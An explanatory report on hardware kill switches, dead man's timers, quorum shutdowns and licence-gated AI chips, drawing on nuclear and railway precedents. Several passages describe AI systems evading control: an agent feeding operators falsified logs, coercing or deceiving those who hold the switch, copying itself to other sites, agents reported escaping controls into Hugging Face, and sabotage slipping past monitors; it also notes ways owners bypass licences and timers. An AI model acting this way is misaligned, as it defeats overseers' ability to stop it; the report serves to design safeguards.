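# Tamper-Evident and Self-Disabling Hardware Safeguards for AI Compute

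## What tamper-evident and self-disabling safeguards are

Tamper-evident and self-disabling hardware safeguards are physical devices on or around a chip that let AI computers run only while authorised people permit it. Some leave a visible trace when anyone interferes with them. Others raise an alarm, erase secret data or disable the machine. Engineers have built such devices for decades to protect bank networks and nuclear weapons. For AI computers, researchers have so far produced mostly designs and a few small prototypes.

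### The machines and the people who hold them

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the enormous amount of simple arithmetic needed to train or run an AI model. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU, which descends from chips that draw video-game graphics. Much of the literature uses Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, as its example. A server is a computer that contains several accelerators alongside ordinary processors. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a data centre is the building that supplies the racks with electricity and cooling. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of developers using more than 100,000 H100s to train a leading model.

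Regulators are interested in high-end AI chips because the chips are physical and scarce. Unlike data or algorithms, they can't be copied without a factory, and very few factories can make them. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues.

The simplest way to control AI chips would be a program that counts how much work each chip does and stops it at a limit. But according to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, if a computer cannot resist physical tampering, "an attacker can simply change the software". Data centres have barriers, sensors and alarms to prevent tampering, but these only keep out strangers, and the operator already has access to the machines. Chip designers have mostly worked to protect users from other people's attacks, whereas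 here, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the users may be the attackers.

### Seals, switches and alarms

An interlock prevents a machine from running unless a set condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not heat with the door open. A dead man's switch stops a machine unless someone keeps renewing permission for it to run. The bar on a lawnmower handle works this way, cutting the motor when the user lets go.

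A medicine bottle with a breakable ring around its cap is tamper-evident. The ring doesn't prevent anyone from opening the bottle, but it lets the next person see that someone has. The chip in a bank card is tamper-resistant, which means it is hard for a thief to read or alter. Either property can be enough to protect a secret. Anderson recounts that engineers set out to make stolen keys worthless after the Walker family had sold US Navy cipher keys to the Russians for over 20 years. They could use a container that made the key hard to extract, or one that made extraction obvious so that the Navy would know to change the key.

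Tamper-responsive devices react as soon as they detect tampering. Some cash boxes carried by security guards stain the banknotes if a thief forces the lid, and early security modules in banks erased their keys when anyone opened the case. A self-disabling device can make itself temporarily or permanently unusable. A phone's SIM card can do both. It locks after three wrong PINs until the owner enters a longer code, and enough wrong attempts at that code disable it permanently.

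A secure enclosure is a sealed or sensing casing around a chip, a board, a server or a whole rack. Its sensors can cause a false trip, which is a shutdown or tamper response when no violation has occurred. Anderson's group bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived. Some modules destroy their secrets if they freeze, and an aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C.

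### Keys, signatures, nonces and secure boot

Most designs for AI chips depend on public and private keys, which are pairs of mathematically related large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. The scheme is safe only as long as nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

A digital signature uses such a pair to show who issued a message. The issuer computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) for a message *m*. Anyone can run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence is a signed message that states how much work a chip may do, and the chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. An owner who cuts the chip open and reads that key still cannot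 forge a licence. The drawback of this permanence is that someone has to replace the hardware if cryptographers break the signature scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes the same point about cryptography in fixed circuits generally.

A valid signature stays valid, so an owner could save an old licence and present it again. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents this. The chip generates a new random number, sends it to the issuer and accepts only a licence that contains it. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so repeats are not a practical concern. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which licences carry rising serial numbers and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one used. This requires memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot roll back. Each licence also names one chip,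 so other chips cannot use it.

Secure boot applies the signature check to a machine's start-up. When the power comes on, a small permanent program verifies the signature on the firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) and starts the firmware only if the check succeeds. The H100 already has secure boot, with keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip during manufacture. It can also produce attestation, signed evidence of a device's identity and the software it runs. But Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share machines, and Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

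### Three purposes that need different designs

One purpose of a shutdown switch is to stop an AI system that misbehaves. The operator wants the switch to work and the opponent is the program on the machine, so the switch has to be out of reach of all software and quick for a person to use. It does not need to withstand physical tampering. In July 2026, US legislators proposed a bill for this purpose. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to throttle or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

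Stopping people from using chips without permission is a harder engineering problem, because the opponent owns the chip or has stolen it. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of accelerators exported to a country from which they might be smuggled elsewhere. Each licence would unlock a fixed amount of work, after which the chip would shut down or slow until it received a new one. The mechanism has to withstand someone with tools, time and spare chips to practise on. Ansari groups these attackers by their resources. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in the licence logic. Better-funded groups could buy equipment that infers secrets from a chip's power use. States have laboratories that can rewire a single chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do that to thousands. Ansari worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect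 a whole production run.

The remaining purpose is to prove to others that one is keeping the rules. Two governments might agree to limit the size of their training runs, but neither would take the other's word for it. They need evidence, but not necessarily the power to stop a machine. The device has to give an outsider convincing evidence of what the chips did without revealing the model or the data, so the owner must be able to trust it too. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for state-level opponents, following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under this standard, a government that attacks its own chips should leave traces. This seems right, but traces are useful only if an inspector looks for them before the forbidden work has achieved its aim.

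The designs differ most clearly when they lose their outside connection. A licensed chip must eventually stop working, because otherwise smugglers could evade the restriction by disconnecting it. A device that only keeps records can continue running and log the gap.

### The precedent of permissive action links

The existing device most similar to these safeguards is the permissive action link, a coded lock on American nuclear weapons. The US government's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) defines it as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code.

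The lock was created to solve a custody problem. Around 1960, American inspectors at allied airfields in Europe saw foreign pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with American bombs, with one young sentry as the only evidence of US control. President Kennedy then ordered the locks. According to *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post on a cryptography mailing list, senior generals thought this meant he distrusted them, but he was actually worried about the host countries and about enemy troops overrunning a base.

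According to the online Nuclear Weapon Archive, early electromechanical versions took a four-digit code. A patient thief could try all 10,000 possibilities. Later versions took six digits and locked up after a limited number of wrong tries. The limit adds more security than the extra digits. If a lock allowed ten guesses at a six-digit code, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

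A thief might also bypass the lock without entering a code. The weapons laboratories worked on this threat from 1961. They built a weapon that becomes useless when someone tampers with it, rather than an indestructible lock. In later types, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass disables the weapon until the plant has reassembled it. The *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* distinguishes two ways of disabling a warhead. A person starts command disablement, which puts essential components out of action without violence. An active protection system detects unauthorised access and automatically damages or destroys critical components. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Defense Department manual, lists both, along with the simpler measure of storing critical parts separately until the order to use the weapon arrives.

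Procedures such as the two-person rule supplement the hardware. The rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice the other doing something wrong. Some early combination locks also had their combinations split in half between two people.

Rules like these depend on people who may find them a nuisance. According to a well-known story, the unlock code at American missile silos was eight zeros for years. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that the story confuses permissive action links with a different set of launch controls. If the story is true of those controls, it still illustrates the problem. Anderson found a similar problem in banks, where managers who each held half of a master key often gave both halves to the repair engineer to save themselves trouble.

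The comparison with AI chips fails in several ways, and the most important is that a weapon sits idle. Permissive action links keep warheads safe in transit and storage, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains, and a warhead that wrongly locks itself only has to go back to the plant. Weapon designers can therefore make failure the default. They include a "weaklink", a part the weapon cannot detonate without, and choose one that fails early in a fire. In the handbook's illustration, the weaklink fails at 450°F, while the "stronglink", a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the explosive until the right signal arrives, lasts until 1,100°F. An accelerator is bought to run all day, at high temperature, among thousands of others. If each one had a single false trip in ten years, a site with 100,000 of them would see about 27 a day.

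Custody also differs, since American bombs stay under American guard while an accelerator goes to its buyer. Arming a weapon is a single, unmistakable act, but the arithmetic of a forbidden training run looks much like that of a permitted one. A lock on a chip therefore has to renew its permission repeatedly or come with some way to distinguish forbidden runs from permitted ones.

### What exists at the end of 2026

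No accelerator on sale appears to have a tamper-responsive casing or a governance-grade off-switch, meaning one that a regulator or a foreign government could rely on against the chip's owner. Nvidia said directly in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia's own statement, *No backdoors no kill switches no spyware*, describes such features as single points of failure.

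Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 passed the US government's test for cryptographic modules at Level 2 of four. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings. Level 3 adds circuits that respond when a cover is opened, but Anderson judged that even Level 3 devices certified under earlier versions of the standard were often easy for experts to attack.

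Ansari's April 2026 survey is the best guide to the industry as a whole. It sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some mechanisms appear in more than one row of the full classification because some versions are closer to use than others.

| Rating by Ansari | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or functional prototypes exist | Physical inspection; cloud companies cutting off customers; export controls |
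| Near-term | Needs engineering, no fundamental research | Location checks in software; chip registries; attestation with commercial hardware |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced in hardware; on-chip metering |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties sign; networking limits inside the chip |

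The off-switches in the third row are small circuits, spread across a chip, that halt it unless it has a fresh licence. Ansari also puts flexHEG there, a design that joins a separate checking processor to a secure enclosure. Remote disablement is listed as speculative too, on political grounds, since many states would not accept foreign control of the switch. Ansari worked from published proposals and took the more cautious view where they disagreed, so the classification would not reflect a chipmaker's unpublished work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader catalogue, similarly lists anti-tamper hardware and the enforcement of limits on computing among the unsolved problems.

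Some parts of these safeguards are already in commercial use. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, a scheme called Intel On Demand. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track its operations and data transfers, though Nvidia built them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them.

Nvidia's newest measure is Fleet Intelligence, software that covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer firms that rent out accelerators, to use the tool. Three days later, Nvidia's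 chief executive told a Senate committee that the tool helps to detect and prevent smuggling but that no company can stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Fleet Intelligence may well catch careless smugglers, but it is a detection tool rather than a lock in the chip.

Congress may ask for more through the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. In mid-November, the Act was still only a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's staff privately called chip tracking feasible, while the industry's trade association called it "potentially infeasible".

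Tracking is the easier task. Many licensing schemes would rely on metering inside the chip. Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this metering, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. If those firms had started in April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and spring 2034.

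## Switches that need a person: power cut-offs, timers and quorums

An electrician could fit a cut-off switch to a data centre's power supply now, whereas chipmakers would need years to build metering into accelerators. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, calling a local cut-off "probably technically trivial". Such switches contain little or no software, so a misbehaving model has almost nothing to hack. Their weak points are the people who operate them and the possibility that the model is also running elsewhere.

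### A contactor that a person keeps closed

A contactor is a heavy-duty electrical switch. A spring pushes its contacts apart, and an electromagnet pulls them together when a small control current flows through its coil. If servers get their power through a contactor, they can run only while the coil has current. Engineers call this energise-to-run.

Adding a clockwork timer turns the contactor into a dead man's switch. The control current passes through the timer, which conducts until it runs down. A person winds the timer, say for 24 hours, and presses a start button. The coil then closes the contacts and powers the servers. If someone rewinds the timer before it reaches zero, the servers keep running. If nobody does, the timer breaks the control circuit, the coil loses its current and the spring opens the contacts, cutting the power. To restart the servers, a person has to wind the timer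 and press the button again.

In an energise-to-run switch, a cut control wire has the same effect as an expired timer, because the coil loses its current and the spring opens the contacts. The same happens if the building loses power. The drawback is that every loose connection in the control circuit also shuts down the servers. An energise-to-trip switch opens only when it receives a current, so a cut wire would disable the safeguard, and the fault might go unnoticed until the safeguard was needed.

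A contactor can still fail in the closed position if a surge welds its contacts together. Engineers deal with this by putting two contactors in series and testing them regularly. Anyone who can open the cabinet can also bypass the timer with a short piece of wire. This is less of a worry when the operator wants the switch to work than when the operator is the opponent, but it is still a reason to lock and inspect the cabinet.

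The contactor also has to sit between the last battery and the processors, because data centres have batteries and generators to carry them through a power cut. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A switch at the substation might therefore achieve nothing until the generators ran out of fuel. According to IBM's *Computer room emergency power off*, a computer with an internal battery also keeps running when someone shuts off the room's power, unless a cable links it to the room's power-off system.

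### How long a fault can run

Suppose someone resets the timer every *T* hours until, at a random moment, something stops the resets, such as intruders locking the operators out. If this happens *t* hours after the last reset, the machines run for another *T* − *t* hours. Since *t* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *T*, they run for *T*/2 on average and *T* at most, or 12 and 24 hours with a 24-hour timer. If an attack then needs *D* hours to do its damage, and *D* is less than *T*, the probability that the timer expires first is *D*/*T*. A weekly timer would interrupt a one-day attack only one time in seven.

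Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, suggests using mechanical breakers with no internet connection to cut power to data centres, internet providers and large network switches worldwide at the same time every week, unless a person at each site had intervened in the preceding three hours. Because the intervention comes before the deadline, a failure could run for slightly longer than *T*. If the operator acts three hours early, a failure could run for up to 171 hours and would run for 87 on average.

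The shared deadline creates a problem for the electricity grid, because power stations have to match demand from moment to moment and a sudden drop leaves them producing too much. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, called for new reliability rules after Virginia lost more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand. If many sites missed Rosenfeld's deadline together, the drop could be even larger. Staggering the deadlines would avoid this.

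Shorter periods reduce the exposure but require more frequent resets. A daily timer needs 365 resets a year and an hourly one needs 8,760, and each missed reset stops the machines. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that each chip could require a message from the authorities every minute. This would cut the average exposure to 30 seconds, but each chip would need 525,600 messages a year. A computer would have to send them, without a person deciding on each one.

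The formula also assumes that the resets stop. Operators who haven't noticed anything wrong will keep winding the timer, and then it never expires.

### Disconnection by vote

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) is a paper design for a more elaborate system that isolates dangerous AI models, with physical fail-safes in case the software defences fail. The mildest, "offline", cuts power to the processors and uses electromechanical devices to disconnect the network and power cables reversibly. In "decapitation", the devices damage the cables, so someone has to replace them by hand before the model can run again. "Immolation" destroys the processors, the cables and the cooling system by fire, flooding or electromagnetic pulse.

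Seven administrators control the system from a separate console. Any three of them can move it to a stricter level of isolation, but five must agree to return it to a looser one. The console and the processors that supervise the model exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, much as the contactor opens when its control wire breaks. Mickens and colleagues do not give the interval between heartbeats, which would determine how long a lost connection could go unnoticed.

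The two quorums make it much easier to stop the system than to restart it. If each of *n* administrators is reachable with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least *k* of them is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. Take seven administrators who are each reachable 80% of the time. The chances that none, one or two respond are 0.00001, 0.00036 and 0.00430. Together these come to about 0.5%, so at least three respond 99.5% of the time. The chances that exactly five, six or seven respond are 0.275, 0.367 and 0.210, which add up to 85%.

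| Chance of reaching each person | At least 3 of 7 (can tighten) | At least 5 of 7 (can relax) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 85.2% |
| 90% | 99.98% | 97.4% |

The top row might describe a holiday weekend. Even then, the administrators could probably stop the system, but they would struggle to restart it.

These percentages hold only if the administrators are unreachable for unrelated reasons. If a telephone outage made all seven unreachable 5% of the time, the chance of reaching three would fall from 99.5% to 94.6%. A second way of contacting them would help during an outage, but appointing more administrators would not.

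The quorums also determine how many administrators an attacker has to corrupt. A model trying to escape would need to win over five of them to loosen its restrictions. It would also need five to block a shutdown, because if it had only four, the other three could still shut it down. Sabotage takes fewer people, since three disgruntled administrators could take the system offline and keep it there by withholding their votes. This bias toward shutdown is sensible for a system that might be dangerous, but it would be expensive for a company that sells access to the model.

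### Emergency power-off buttons

Data centres already have a manual cut-off, the emergency power-off button, which disconnects a whole computer room so that firefighters can work safely. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off*, for example, describes a server room with a covered button at each exit door, any of which cuts the power to everything inside. Miller (2007), in *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button*, traces the idea to a 1959 fire at the Pentagon that destroyed three IBM mainframes and caused $6.9 million in damage.

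The buttons have caused many outages. Miller reports figures that Richard Sawyer, a data-centre consultant, collected from suppliers of backup power systems. One supplier recorded 20 incidents involving the button between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13% of all backup power failures in that period. Another found that the button caused 26% of the failures due to human error, often when delivery people, cleaners or outside contractors were present. These figures are almost 20 years old and give the button's share of failures, not the chance of an outage at any one site.

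Many of the accidents happen because the button is near a door. At a financial institution that managed $3 trillion, a delivery person who wanted to leave pressed a red button instead of a grey one. In August 2021 the control centre of the New York subway lost power. *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (Donelan, 2021) quotes the official findings that the most likely cause was a person pressing the emergency button. The button had no protective cover.

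Some people press the power cut-off button on purpose. Late on a Sunday night in April 2007, a disgruntled technician used one to shut down the data centre that controls California's electricity grid. Officials said the outage could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours.

Sawyer recommended a cover with an alarm, cameras, and a procedure with several deliberate steps. He also wanted separate buttons for the computers and the cooling, so that one mistake could not stop both. An AI cut-off could avoid more accidents than a fire button, since it could be in a locked room that cleaners never enter instead of beside an exit where a stranger can find it in smoke. That would not have stopped the technician in California, who worked there, but a two-person rule like the one for nuclear weapons might have.

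### Drivers who press without looking

The simplest dead man's switch on a train is a pedal. Its main flaw, according to Wikipedia's *Dead-man's vigilance device*, is that it can stay down permanently, by accident or because someone has wedged it. Vigilance devices therefore require the driver to release a pedal or press a button at intervals.

Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, studied one such device after two freight trains collided in New South Wales in 1997. If no one in the crew pressed a button for 60 seconds, a light flashed, a bell rang and the brakes came on. The crew passed stop signals but kept pressing the button until a collision was inevitable. Haworth and colleagues concluded that people can operate the device with little or no conscious attention.

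The device can also miss a driver who falls asleep for a moment. In a collision at London's King's Cross station, described in the magazine Rail Engineer, the driver braked briefly on entering the platform and then apparently had a microsleep. Nine seconds passed before the emergency brake came on, and the train hit the buffers at about 4 mph. A device with a 60-second cycle would have a 15% chance of prompting the driver in any given nine seconds.

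Another failure is more worrying for data centres because it involved automation. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* reports an American investigation of a locomotive whose automatic horn repeated the warning pattern for road crossings after one push of a pedal. Each blast reset the alertness device, as if the engineer had sounded the horn by hand, so the device never raised an alarm or applied the brakes. Data centre staff could easily do the same on purpose, by writing a script to perform the daily reset or giving the job to an AI agent. A clockwork timer makes this harder, though a cheap motor could wind it.

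Railways vary the interval between prompts to keep drivers from responding out of habit. Railway News' *The Ultimate Safety Net* gives a typical range of 30 to 90 seconds, with random variation. More frequent prompts can distract drivers. In *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, a notice from Australia's transport safety bureau, someone complained that prompts could come every 25 seconds and drew drivers' eyes away from the track.

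A data centre has more time, so a reset could require some work. The operator might have to walk to an independent electricity meter, enter the reading and explain any large change since the day before. This would show that a person had looked at the meter, but not that they had understood the reading. Haworth and colleagues expected their own improvements to reduce the chance of another such collision but not to eliminate it. The same is probably true here, because almost all of the 365 resets in a year would be uneventful.

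### Reactors and refineries

The fastest shutdowns in nuclear reactors are automatic. In many pressurised-water reactors, electromagnetic grips hold the control rods above the core. If instruments detect a dangerous pressure or temperature, circuit breakers cut the current to the grips and the rods drop into the core, which stops the chain reaction. Operators can also cut the current by hand, and a power failure also makes the rods drop. This is the energise-to-run principle again, but with instruments that monitor the process continuously.

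*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing by researchers at Georgetown University, makes a similar comparison with refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process under hazardous conditions. The comparison holds for the switch but not for the sensors. Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a vessel will burst and set the trip below it, but nobody has an equivalent gauge for whether a model is deceiving its operators. An instrument could stop a data centre that draws more power than its permit allows, but a person still has to judge whether to stop a model for its behaviour.

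### Copies and other sites

A power switch cannot stop a copy of the model running on someone else's machines. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutdown relatively straightforward while an AI system is confined to data centres, but do not know whether it would be feasible once the system had spread widely across personal computers. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere before people detect it and issue the order.

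A daily timer is far too slow to prevent someone from copying a model. Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 11 minutes. A physical limit on the outgoing connection would offer more protection. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take 75 days, although a busy commercial service would need a faster connection.

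A copy of an AI system still needs somewhere to run. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the objection that software can move by arguing that a deployment drawing hundreds of megawatts can't move as easily, because it needs land, cooling, transformers and often several permits. This is a strong reply for training a large model or running a great many copies at once, but a weaker one for a single copy. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible hiding places are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. A power cut-off can therefore remove most of an AI system's capacity without eliminating the system.

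Ordinary commercial services raise a related problem because they already run at many sites. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says, "There's no single plug to pull." If a service ran in 20 data centres, each with its own seven administrators who could be reached 80% of the time, the chance of reaching at least three would be about 0.995 at any one site and 0.995^20, or about 91%, at all 20. Timers do better here because they need no order, so a site will shut itself down when its timer expires even if nobody can find its operators.

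Someone also has to know which switch to use. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the person with technical control of a switch may not work for the company that made the model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The model's developer would have no control over the machines, and cutting the building's power would disconnect the other tenants too. A contactor on each rack would limit the disruption if the operator knew which racks the firm was using.

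### Pressure on the people who hold the switch

A capable AI system might target the people who can order a shutdown instead of the switch itself. Colgan and colleagues list persuasion, deception and coercion as ways it could stop them from giving the order. In the scenario they describe, an AI agent feeds a firm falsified logs for weeks, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

A quorum protects against this only if its members get their information separately. Suppose each of seven administrators has a 20% chance of being fooled. If they judge independently, the chance that five or more are fooled is about 0.5%. But if all seven rely on the same falsified log, the chance is close to 20%, about the same as for a single administrator. It would be better for one of them to read the electricity meter and another to get traffic records directly from the network provider.

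A timer does not protect against coercion, since anyone who can threaten the operators can make them wind it. Rosenfeld hopes that AI systems that knew about the breakers would hesitate to eliminate the people who keep the power on. That may be right, but the systems would then have a reason to deceive those people.

Commercial pressure is probably more common. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and hurts a company's competitive position. A timer shuts the machines down unless someone resets it, but it doesn't change this incentive. Someone who works for the company that loses money when the timer expires will be inclined to reset it. An outside keyholder would have less reason to do so, but would also know less about what the machines were doing.

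### What laboratories had built by late 2026

At a conference in Santa Clara in September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches built into hardware (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*). He objected that safety work "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware", according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He wanted to make sure that people can, though he did not claim that they had lost the ability. He asked for real-time kill switches in clusters of AI machines, measurements that would reveal abnormal behaviour, and protected ways of running programs on the chips.

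A year later, most of what the laboratories had built was software. Axios reports that OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be acting dangerously. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Like a dead man's switch, this procedure makes a pause the default, but only after the monitor detects a problem. OpenAI said that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

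In tests reported with its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined whether its monitor could detect sabotage by running 40 simulated attacks past it ten times each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time, so an automatic shutdown triggered by the monitor would never have responded to those 20.

The software company MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to act. This is more precise than cutting the power to a building, and using it by mistake causes much less disruption. But it depends on software continuing to work as its operators intend, which Ho did not want to assume.

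## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

Cutting the power works only if someone knows which building the chips are in. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Between hundreds of thousands and several million of the rest have no known owner.

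A regulator cannot switch off a missing chip by sending it a message, because whoever has the chip can block the message by unplugging the network cable or putting the machine in a shielded room. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that such a chip needs a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless its permission to run is renewed. Blocking outside messages would then block the renewals, and the chip would stop.

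The idea is common in policy work. The think tank CNAS (2024) described "operating licenses" that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found firmware-enforced licences in three and kill switches in four.

### Licences checked by firmware

The quickest way to add a licence check is to update the firmware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed such an update for accelerators that customers already own. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip does not need a constant connection to the regulator. Each licence grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second.

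After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence's serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance of cycles is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and lets the chip work. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. If the firmware finds none, it sends an error message and the chip does no computing.

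Clock cycles measure time in use rather than work done, but every accelerator can count them. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a meter could track, such as energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory. Tracking several at once would make tampering harder, because the firmware could compare the readings. In Petrie's scheme, a chip whose readings did not match would discard the rest of its allowance.

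The hardest part is recording which licences the chip has used. If the owner can rewrite that record, they can reuse one licence indefinitely. The H100 probably has suitable memory, because it already keeps a tamper-resistant record of the oldest firmware version it may run. Petrie suggests storing the licence record in the H100's spare fuses, which the chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that there are tens or hundreds of them. If each licence burned one fuse and a chip had 100 to spare, it could accept a new licence only once every 18 days on average over a five-year life. A regulator who refused a renewal might then wait 18 days for the refusal to take effect.

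A chip would take longer to stop if its owner had saved up licences. To prevent this, regulators could issue more licences only after receiving attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones. An owner might also reinstall old firmware from before the licence check existed. The chipmaker signed that firmware too, so the signature check alone would let it run. The record of the oldest permitted version blocks the old firmware, provided that someone has updated the record to exclude it. An owner could likewise reinstall any later release with a flaw until the record excludes that release.

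In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop and could be in use within a year. The change seemed simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia had added to some gaming GPUs in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. By the end of 2026, no chipmaker appears to have released such an update. Petrie accepted that the scheme would be vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

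RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting it. A smuggler with 10,000 such chips would have the equivalent of 100, and a 100-day training run would take 27 years. An honest owner whose licence lapsed by mistake would still have a chip that responds to tests and can accept a renewal. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, which is good evidence that chips can lock features behind a licence but weaker evidence that the locks would hold. An owner whose accelerator licence expires loses nearly all the performance they paid for, so they have far more reason to attack the lock than Intel's customers, who pay to unlock extra features.

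### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker who defeats the firmware check has the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design replaces this single check with thousands of security blocks spread across the chip. Each block does a small job that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. A block works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it does not do its job.
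2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, using a circuit of about 70 transistors whose timing varies unpredictably.
3. A small processor elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks. The owner passes them to the authoriser, the body that grants licences.
4. The authoriser uses its private key to sign a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
5. The block checks the signature on its licence with a public key that is part of the circuit itself. If the signature is valid for the current nonce, the block adds the amount in the licence to its allowance.
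6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The block holds no secrets for an attacker to extract. The equipment that carries the messages needs no special protection, because an altered licence fails the check. Unplugging a chip to steal it erases any remaining allowance. Owners cannot hoard licence files, because each file works with only one nonce. They might, however, build up a large allowance on a chip that stays switched on.

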